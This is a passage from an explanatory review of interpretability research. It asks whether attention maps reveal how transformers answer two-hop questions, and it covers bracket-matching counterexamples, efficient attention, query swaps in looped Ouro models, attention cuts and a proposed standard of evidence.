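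"Attention is not not Explanation" first replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones. On two news datasets, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. The paper dropped both datasets, because a network that does not need attention cannot show whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The paper also trained eight networks with different seeds to measure how much the weights vary by chance, and they varied a lot for patients without diabetes.

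Next they trained whole networks to copy the original's predictions while attending differently, and this worked. On film reviews, one such network scored 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, although its attention differed by 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. The alternative attention patterns were less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace, but a trained network produced them.

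The strongest evidence in favour of attention came from giving the attention weights to another model, which processed each word separately and had to combine them using a fixed set of weights.

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights from the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
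| Weights from the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Except on the anemia records, the original attention weights were much more useful than the alternatives, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. This does not show that the original network relied on those words, since another network made the same predictions while attending to different words.

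"Attention is not Explanation" and Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, "Attention is not not Explanation", disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that anyone looking for the one true account of a prediction should be wary of attention weights. They mainly dispute how strong the first paper's evidence was and what counts as an explanation.

Their results do not directly apply to the box prompt. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that this debate mostly concerned classifiers, not models that generate text. A recurrent network also moves information between words without attention, whereas attention is the only way a transformer can bring "red" to the final "is". Attention must therefore matter somewhere in the box prompt, but the attention pattern may not show what the transformer computes.

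### Solving brackets with equal attention

Wen, Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with strings of brackets in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023). A string such as [()] is valid because its brackets close in the right order, while ([)] is not. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to know the most recent bracket that is still open, so one would expect it to attend to that bracket.

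It doesn't have to. Take the unfinished string

> ( [ ]

with a start marker in front. Suppose the answer position gives each of the four tokens a weight of 1/4. The value at "(" is a vector p, the value at "[" is a vector q, the value at "]" is −q, and the value at the start marker is zero. The total is

p/4 + q/4 − q/4 + 0 = p/4.

After the matched pair cancels out, only the open "(" is left, so an MLP can compute that the next closing bracket must be ")". The attention map doesn't show this, because "(" has the same weight as the brackets in the matched pair.

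Wen and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a two-layer transformer whose first layer records only the type and depth of each bracket needs this kind of cancelling to make optimal predictions at every length. The cancelling is also sufficient with suitable values and a large enough MLP. Many attention patterns satisfy the requirement, including equal weights everywhere. They also trained transformers with attention fixed to equal weights, and these reached over 99% accuracy.

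The researchers then let two-layer transformers learn their own attention patterns. All reached at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training, but most did not attend mainly to the waiting bracket. Across 40 random initialisations, the average squared difference between two models' attention maps of the same string was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 expected for random maps. When the researchers fixed the first layer so that it supplied only type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24. In this case, much of the difference between models seems to have come from letting the first layer vary.

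One reason for caution is that the trained models did much worse on strings about 16 times longer than those in training. They had not learned a fully general method, so some of the variety in their attention maps may reflect different imperfect methods. The model with equal weights is the clearer counterexample because we know its pattern is the same for every string of a given length.

### Clear patterns with no role in the answer

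An attention map can also look meaningful when it has no effect on the output. Wen and colleagues prove that any choice of query and key matrices, in any number of layers, can belong to a transformer that outputs zero for every input. Their proof sets the final output layer to zero. In the box prompt, such a network could attend from "is" to "3" and then to "red", exactly as in sequential lookup, yet give every colour the same score.

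This proposition tells us little about working models, because a network with no output cannot answer "red". Better evidence comes from models that Wen and colleagues trained to copy strings of brackets, where the right output at each position is the token already there. A four-layer model did this with over 96% accuracy. One of its layers attended mainly to closing brackets, and another avoided one type of bracket. Both patterns are easy to describe, but neither has anything to do with copying, which the model could do by passing each token along the residual stream.

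In another four-layer copying model, some maps showed each position attending to itself, which fits the task. The misleading maps were as easy to describe as the accurate ones, so a pattern's tidiness is not itself a sign that it matters.

Copying is an extreme case because it requires no information from other positions. As with the news articles in Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments, a model can do the task whatever its attention pattern is. Two-hop questions about facts in the prompt do require attention, so a readable pattern is more likely to be relevant to the answer. However, a large model has hundreds of heads, and on any particular question, most of their patterns may matter as little as those in the copying models.

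### When maps match the mechanism

Attention maps from some small networks are worth taking seriously. In Guo and colleagues' three-layer network, the final maps match the whole sequential lookup. The design also avoids most of the problems described above, because no layer has a second head that could cancel the first, and the MLPs hardly matter. Sanford and colleagues' maps are also unusually good evidence because they matched specific jumps the theory had predicted.

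Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, defend attention more generally. Different weights can give a head exactly the same output, and this is always possible when the number of tokens exceeds the dimension of the head's values by more than one. Naim and Asher therefore remove the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output.

Let each row of a matrix T be what one token's value would add to the residual stream. If A is the matrix of attention weights, the head's output is AT. Naim and Asher project each row of A onto the space spanned by the columns of T and a column of ones, and call the result efficient attention. Replacing A with its efficient attention leaves the output unchanged, and each row still adds up to one. Any two sets of attention weights that produce the same output have the same efficient attention.

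The table applies this to a simplified case with three tokens and values of a single number each.

| | Ann (value 0) | 3 (value 1) | red (value 3) | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of weights | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 1.49 |
| Second set of weights | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 1.49 |
| Efficient form of both | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 1.49 |
| Third set of weights | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
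| Efficient form of the third | 0.70 | 0.43 | −0.13 | 0.04 |

The first set appears to bypass the bridge and the second gives the bridge most of the weight, but the head does the same thing in both cases. Efficient attention correctly treats the two sets as equivalent.

The last row shows a mistake in the paper. Naim and Asher say that efficient weights are never negative and therefore always form a probability distribution, which they consider important for interpretation, but one weight here is −0.13. The row also gives "3" a weight of 0.43, although its original attention weight was 0.01. Efficient attention identifies what the head outputs, but it can be a poor guide to which tokens the head attended to.

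The method also considers only the head's output, and later layers can produce the same answer from two different outputs. Naim and Asher tested it on the older kind of architecture that Wiegreffe and Pinter used, not on transformers. The problem it solves may not arise for short prompts. For example, the heads of Llama 2 7B have 128 dimensions, so with a 24-token prompt there may be no other attention weights that give the same output.

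### Finding the evidence and explaining the answer

Attention can be very effective for finding the bridge entity. *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it to improve document search for multi-hop questions. Ordinary search compares the question with each document, so it can miss a document about a bridge entity that the question does not name. For a question about the paternal grandmother of Princess Augusta of Waldeck-Pyrmont, ordinary search kept returning documents about King George II of Great Britain instead of documents about her father, George II, Prince of Waldeck.

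Their system uses Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a model that turns text into vectors for search and does not write answers. To find heads that attend to the bridge, they calculate a Bridge Focus Score for each one:

1. For each token of the question, add up the head's attention weights on the words that name the bridge.
2. Average these sums over all tokens of the question.
3. Average the results over many examples.

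In the box prompt, suppose the weights from "Ann", "'s", "colour" and "is" to the words "box 3" add up to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The score for this prompt is 0.3.

The high scores were mostly in a few heads in the middle to late layers. Song and colleagues chose eight of the 32 heads in one layer. For each new question, the system finds the passage these heads attend to most, uses it as a clue for another search, and repeats. The table shows the percentage of supporting documents the system finds when it keeps its five best search paths. The other methods return the same number of documents.

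| Method | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search with the same model | 63.8% | 72.8% | 86.1% |
| Attention-guided search | 76.5% | 89.1% | 86.4% |
| The same, with the whole previous document as the clue | 66.8% | 71.1% | 78.0% |

The last row is a control that keeps the repeated searches but removes the attention-based clue, and most or all of the gain disappears. The heads were chosen using 2WikiMultihopQA, so the improvement on MuSiQue shows that they are useful on other data too. Performance on HotpotQA hardly improves, probably because many of its questions have shortcuts that need only one document.

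This is strong evidence that some heads locate bridging passages. But Song and colleagues say their results do not explain how the model performs multi-hop reasoning. The model never answers the question, so there is no answer to attribute to the heads. The score also averages over all the question's tokens, whereas a bypass concerns only the answer position.

A head is useful for search if its attention weight falls in the right place. To explain an answer, it must also move information from that place that affects the output. A head that always attends from "is" to "Ann has box 3" would work well for search even if its values were all zero. In the double induction head, the answer position's attention helps produce the answer, but it falls on "red", so it would not help find the sentence about Ann.

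Studies of whether heads with readable patterns matter have reached different conclusions, depending on how they measured importance. According to Wen and colleagues, Kovaleva and colleagues (2019) switched off one head at a time and found that the most important heads usually had no readable pattern. Voita and colleagues (2019) gradually removed heads while retraining the rest of the model, and most of the surviving heads had a recognisable function. This result is more encouraging for reading attention patterns, but retraining can change the remaining heads, so it may not hold for the original model.

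### When a map is informative

Attention maps are most useful for ruling out a route that information could take. To show that a model did not use "Ann has box 3", the maps must have almost no weight on that sentence from any later token, in any head or layer. If the value vectors there are not unusually large, very little information can leave the sentence, and the model must have produced "red" some other way. Near-zero weight from the answer position alone is much weaker evidence, because the information could still reach that position through another token.

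It takes more to show that the model did use the box. A map is good evidence of this under the following conditions, most of which require information that the map itself does not contain:

- The map covers all layers and heads, and includes tokens that could pass the fact on, such as "red" and the second "Ann".
- We know what each token's state contains at the moment another token reads it. This is simple in the first layer, but later it requires probes or interventions.
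- We know how much each value raises or lowers "red" relative to "blue", and have added up these effects across heads.
- The MLPs contribute little to the choice of colour, or we have measured their contribution separately.
- The possible mechanisms predict different maps. The last layer alone, for example, cannot separate sequential lookup from the double induction head.

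## Interventions that tell the mechanisms apart

A model that uses Ann's box and a model that ignores it can have the same attention map. But they should respond differently when a researcher changes the box in the prompt, blocks some of the attention, or moves an internal state from one prompt to another.

### What each mechanism predicts

These tests use the original box prompt:

> Ann has box 3. Box 3 holds red. Ben has box 7. Box 7 holds blue. Ann's colour is

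The table lists the answer each mechanism predicts. "Composition" means the double induction head, and "shortcut" means naming the first colour. "Fails" means the model has lost information it needs to choose "red". The attention cuts apply in every layer and to the whole question, "Ann's colour is". If they applied only to the final "is", the model could fetch the box number at the second "Ann" and pass it on to "is".

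| Change | Sequential lookup | Composition at the fact tokens | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben exchange boxes in the prompt | blue | blue | red |
| The question cannot attend to "Ann has box 3" | fails | red | red |
| The question cannot attend to "Box 3 holds red" | fails | fails | fails |
| "Box 3 holds red" cannot attend to "Ann has box 3" | red | fails | red |
| No later token can attend to "Ann has box 3" | fails | fails | red |
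| The answer position receives its state from a prompt where Ann has box 7 and box 7 holds green | blue | red | red |
| "Red" and "blue" receive their states from the prompt with exchanged boxes | red | blue | red |

The state at the answer position must come from a layer where sequential lookup has fetched the box but not yet the colour. The states at "red" and "blue" must come from a layer where the double induction head has already combined the facts.

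Exchanging the boxes reveals the shortcut, and cutting attention between the two facts reveals composition, so the two tests together can distinguish the three mechanisms. Cutting the question off from "Ann has box 3" is less useful. If the model still answers "red", it could be using either composition or the shortcut, the same ambiguity that a bypass leaves.

The exchange test needs more than two chains. With only two, a model could name the first colour if the first two box numbers match and the second colour if they differ. It would then answer correctly before and after the exchange without looking up Ann's box. This rule fails when the prompt has more people and boxes in random order.

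The predictions also depend on the order of the facts. If the colours come first, then under composition "Ann has box 3" carries the combined result, so the question needs to attend to it but not to "Box 3 holds red". The cut between the facts must also be reversed, so that it stops "Ann has box 3" from attending to "Box 3 holds red".

A network may also have several routes to the same answer, so cutting one can have little effect. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found this redundancy in a small model that had to recall a codeword from earlier in the text. Removing any one of four heads lowered accuracy from 84% to 60% at worst, but removing all four lowered it to 15%.

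### Giving the first loop a later query

The two looped models that Mu and Wang tested, Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B, failed on many two-hop questions after the first loop but answered 94% and 99.5% correctly after the third. Every loop uses the same weights, so a query from loop 3 fits the same attention head in loop 1. The researchers used this to find out what the later loops add:

1. They selected the questions that a model got wrong after loop 1 and right after loop 3. Out of 600, there were 245 for the smaller model and 223 for the larger one.
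2. They saved the answer position's query from every head and layer in loop 3.
3. They ran loop 1 again with these queries in place of its own. The keys and values at all earlier tokens stayed the same.
4. They checked which of the four colours the model ranked first after loop 1.

The loop-3 queries corrected 90% of the selected errors in Ouro-1.4B and 97% in Ouro-2.6B. Loop-3 queries from another question corrected only 24% and 21%, about the rate expected from choosing among four colours at random. The correction therefore depends on queries computed for the same question.

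The researchers then tried the reverse on new scenes, moving keys and values from loop 3 into loop 1 and leaving the queries alone.

| Moved from loop 3 into loop 1 | Errors corrected, Ouro-1.4B | Errors corrected, Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries at the answer position | 87% | 98% |
| Keys and values at the two relevant facts | 26% | 33% |
| Keys and values at all earlier tokens | 14% | 11% |

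This suggests that the facts are already usable in loop 1, and that the answer position fails mostly because its attention query targets the wrong information. The result is also stronger evidence than a successful back-patch, because Mu and Wang chose the loops and layers in advance instead of searching for a working pair for each question.

However, the later loops normally change more than the queries. Keeping the answer position's queries in their loop-1 state throughout loops 2 to 4 removed the whole improvement in two-hop accuracy. Doing the same to the attention values at the two relevant facts also removed almost all of the improvement in Ouro-1.4B and all of it in Ouro-2.6B. Late queries can correct most of the errors on their own, but the models ordinarily rely on updated values at the facts as well.

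To test whether the queries matter for combining facts and not just for looking up a colour, Mu and Wang added a question that names the box: "What color is in box D which Bob has?" Freezing the queries lowered Ouro-2.6B's accuracy by 35 percentage points on the two-hop question but only 5 on the added question. In Ouro-1.4B the drops were 38 and 21 points, so its queries also seem to help with ordinary lookup.

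The experiment does not show where the model works out the box. It replaced 384 queries in the smaller model and 768 in the larger one, so loop 1 received information from loop 3 at every layer. The model could have worked out the box at an earlier token in the question and passed the result to the answer position.

The result for Ouro-1.4B is also more limited because its first loop does not generate a colour, with or without the new queries. Replacing the queries only changes how the loop ranks the four options. In Ouro-2.6B, the late queries made the first loop generate the right colour for 90% of the selected questions, compared with 20% when the queries came from another question.

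### A swap with four possible answers

The late queries could contain the box number, but they could also contain the answer itself or the position of the line to read. Mu and Wang separated these possibilities by moving queries between two prompts about the same person. Here is an example in the format of the box prompt:

| | Recipient prompt | Donor prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Box 3 holds red | Box 5 holds blue |
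| Line 2 | Box 7 holds blue | Box 3 holds yellow |
| Line 3 | Box 5 holds yellow | Box 7 holds green |
| Line 4 | Box 9 holds green | Box 9 holds red |
| Ann's box | 3 | 7 |

The model runs on the recipient prompt but receives the donor's loop-3 queries. An answer of "red" means the swap had no effect, and "green" means the queries carried the donor's answer. If the queries carry the bridge, the model looks up box 7 in the recipient prompt and answers "blue". If they carry a line position, it reads line 3 and answers "yellow".

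*Test, then Route* (2026) uses a similar design for if–then rules. In some of its prompts, the condition is true but the answer is the word that normally means false.

The table shows the share of predictions for each colour in loop 1.

| Answer in the example | What it follows | 1.4B, no swap | 1.4B, swap | 2.6B, no swap | 2.6B, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | The recipient's own box | 56.3% | 15.5% | 68.0% | 9.0% |
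| Blue | The donor's bridge | 10.5% | 45.0% | 10.3% | 48.0% |
| Green | The donor's answer | 15.3% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 8.2% |
| Yellow | The line of the donor's answer | 17.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% | 34.8% |

Predictions followed the donor's bridge more often than anything else in both models, but still less than half the time (45% and 48%). Only 13% and 8% matched the donor's answer, which is good evidence that the queries do not simply carry the answer. The predictions followed the line position in 26% and 35% of cases. Mu and Wang note that 26% is about what guessing would give, although it is higher than the 17.8% without a swap.

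The result is also evidence that composition at the fact tokens isn't the whole explanation. If the tokens of "Ann has box 3" already encoded "red", the query at the answer position would only need to match "Ann". Both questions are about Ann, so the donor's queries should still retrieve "red".

### The bridge or its line

An answer that follows the line position may not come from a shortcut. Mu and Wang shuffled the lines, so no fixed position would reliably contain the right colour. The donor run could have used Ann's box to find the right line and then kept only that line's position.

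*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) gives evidence that models represent facts by position in this way. Zhou used lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and measured how the state at the last token changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. The average change over many lists acts as a direction meaning "go from the first fact to the second". When Zhou added such directions to questions about new lists of four facts, Qwen2.5-7B gave the answer from the intended position 84% of the time, compared with 54% for a Gemma model and 36% for a Llama model. Random directions almost never worked.

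These were one-hop questions, but the same representation could explain the line-position answers in Ouro. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) also distinguishes retrieval by position from retrieval by the entity's name.

Mu and Wang did not vary the line order independently of the boxes, so their test cannot fully separate these two explanations. They adapted it from *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026), which did vary line order and boxes independently. Kale and colleagues also included a reference answer that neither explanation predicts, and measured how much more a swap raised the score of the bridge's answer, or of the answer on the donor's line, than the score of the reference.

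In Nemotron-H, which combines attention with recurrent layers (layers that keep a running memory of the text), the bridge effect was 1.13 and the line effect was 0.36. In Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer, the bridge effect was 0.86 and the line effect was 0.87. A mixture of bridge and position therefore also occurs in models that are not looped.

Kale and colleagues also tested what the donor and recipient need to have in common. In Nemotron-H, a donor that shared only the bridge multiplied the odds of the bridge's answer, relative to the recipient's other options, by 3.4. Donors that shared only the answer or only the line lowered the odds. This is strong evidence that the bridge matters, even though the transferred state also contains information about position.

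### Other fact orders and natural questions

Mu and Wang's main experiments put the colours first, so the crossed swap does not show what the Ouro models do with the original box prompt, where "red" can receive Ann's name.

The researchers shuffled the facts in four other formats: lockers, rooms, cars and a short story. The late queries corrected 52% to 71% of errors in Ouro-1.4B and 60% to 79% in Ouro-2.6B, fewer than before. The researchers did not repeat the crossed swap in these formats, so it is unclear whether the queries still carried the bridge.

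The results were weaker on natural questions. Mu and Wang used two-hop questions from 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, with the relevant passages in the prompt. In Ouro-2.6B, late queries corrected 34% of the selected errors, compared with 19% for queries from another question. On new questions, the figures were 32% and 24%. Ouro-1.4B showed almost no difference (7% and 6%), even though its accuracy rose from 78% to 93% over the loops.

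Replacing the queries in only the last quarter of the layers worked better in Ouro-2.6B, correcting 63% of the errors. But queries from another question also corrected 33%, so much of this effect doesn't depend on the particular question.

The crossed swap showed no clear sign of the bridge on natural questions. Ouro-2.6B followed the donor's bridge on 27.7% of 711 pairs, compared with 26.2% when the queries came from an unrelated question and 25.7% with no swap. The model might answer these questions another way, or its queries might contain the bridge in a form that does not transfer between prompts. The synthetic results are not enough to explain how the model answers natural questions.

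### What an attention cut leaves in place

Even when the direct link between a fact and the answer position is cut, information from the fact can still reach that position through other tokens.

Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (*Ask Twice, Look Twice*, 2026) ran into this problem with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They stopped the answer position from attending to the question in all 36 text layers and measured accuracy on 250 yes/no items.

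| Attention the answer position loses | Question before the image | Question after the image |
|---|---|---|
| To the question | +0.4 points | −5.6 points |
| To the image | −9.6 points | 0.0 points |
| To random text of the same length | +0.4 points | −0.8 points |

When the question came after the image, accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 53.2%. The researchers attribute the small drop to the tokens between the question and the answer position, which already contain information from the question and can pass it on. This is plausible, but accuracy started close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall.

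When the question came before the image, cutting the direct link to the question had no effect. In this order, the image tokens could attend to the question, and their states changed when it was present. A cut that has no effect therefore shows only that the model doesn't need the direct link; it may still need the information.

In the box prompt, the relay could be the second "Ann", the full stop after "Ann has box 3", or part of the sentence about Ben, so the table of predictions includes a cut from every later token. If the model can still distinguish "red" from "blue" after that cut, it is not using Ann's box. If it can't, restoring the links a few at a time can show which route is enough.

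Attention weights have to add up to one, so blocking a token also increases the weights on all the others. If a head puts 0.80 of its weight on "3", blocking that token makes every remaining weight five times as large. The model might then fail because it reads too much from other tokens, rather than because it lacks the box number. Blocking a similar amount of attention to irrelevant text helps rule this out.

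### One random control can mislead

The result of such a control can depend heavily on which parts of the model it happens to affect. Xu tested this while looking for induction heads in Pythia 1B. The intact model continued repeated sequences of random tokens correctly only 4.05% of the time. Switching off 11 heads that seemed to perform induction reduced accuracy to zero.

As a control, Xu switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers, and accuracy rose to 36.05%. With eight other random sets of heads, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. The lowest result would have made a random set of heads look almost as necessary as the induction heads, and the highest would have suggested that removing heads greatly improves the model.

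Xu found no consistent reason for the variation. The same test on OLMo 1B gave much more stable results, from 0.75% to 1.95%, compared with 1.00% for the intact model. Xu recommends at least five random draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect. For the box prompt, researchers could use several sets of heads or irrelevant tokens and report the full range of results.

### Several explanations can pass the same tests

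Even perfect results may not identify a single mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might do the calculation.

One study found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 valid interpretations in terms of logic gates (simple operations such as AND and OR), for a total of more than 45,000.

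The researchers then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for their intermediate values in the network. For both algorithms, swapping internal states gave exactly the predicted results. There were 159 ways to match the algorithms to the network's neurons.

Two descriptions of a network can pass the same tests but disagree about its intermediate steps. For example, a network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", which uses the intermediate value "A and B", or as "A but not B, or B but not A", which does not. If both descriptions pass every test, the tests do not show whether the network computes "A and B".

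The networks were far simpler than transformers and had no attention. XOR also has only four possible inputs, while the box prompt can have many combinations of people, boxes and colours. This gives researchers more chances to find a case where two explanations lead to different predictions. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell, though only up to four gates. Larger networks had more valid explanations, so scale alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

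For two-hop questions, it is therefore safer to claim that the answer depends on the bridge than that one particular set of heads is the mechanism. Many different circuits could use Ann's box, and a crossed swap can provide evidence that the answer depends on it without identifying all of those circuits.

### A minimum standard of evidence

To claim that a model reasoned through the bridge, researchers should show at least the following:

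1. The model answers correctly when the bridge changes, in prompts where known shortcuts give a different answer.
2. Changing the bridge inside the network makes the model give the recipient prompt's answer for the new bridge. This answer must differ from the donor's answer, the recipient's original answer and the answer at the donor's line position.
3. A state that represents the same bridge but comes from a different context leaves the answer unchanged, as in the tests on stored facts by Zhang and colleagues and in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*
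4. States from unrelated questions and several random interventions of the same size have much smaller effects.
5. The results include the share of questions on which the model followed the bridge, so that a mixture of mechanisms does not look like a single one.

When the facts are stored in the model, researchers cannot exchange boxes in the prompt, but they can change the bridge inside the network, as in the swap of Texas for California. They can show that the model uses the bridge without cutting attention. To show where the model combines facts in the prompt, they need to cut attention, including paths through possible relay tokens. A claim about what a type of training usually produces also requires models trained from several seeds.

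By this standard, Mu and Wang have good but incomplete evidence that the Ouro models use the bridge on synthetic questions. The answer followed the bridge in fewer than half of the swaps, and the experiment had no control with the same bridge in a different context. Their evidence on natural questions does not meet the standard.
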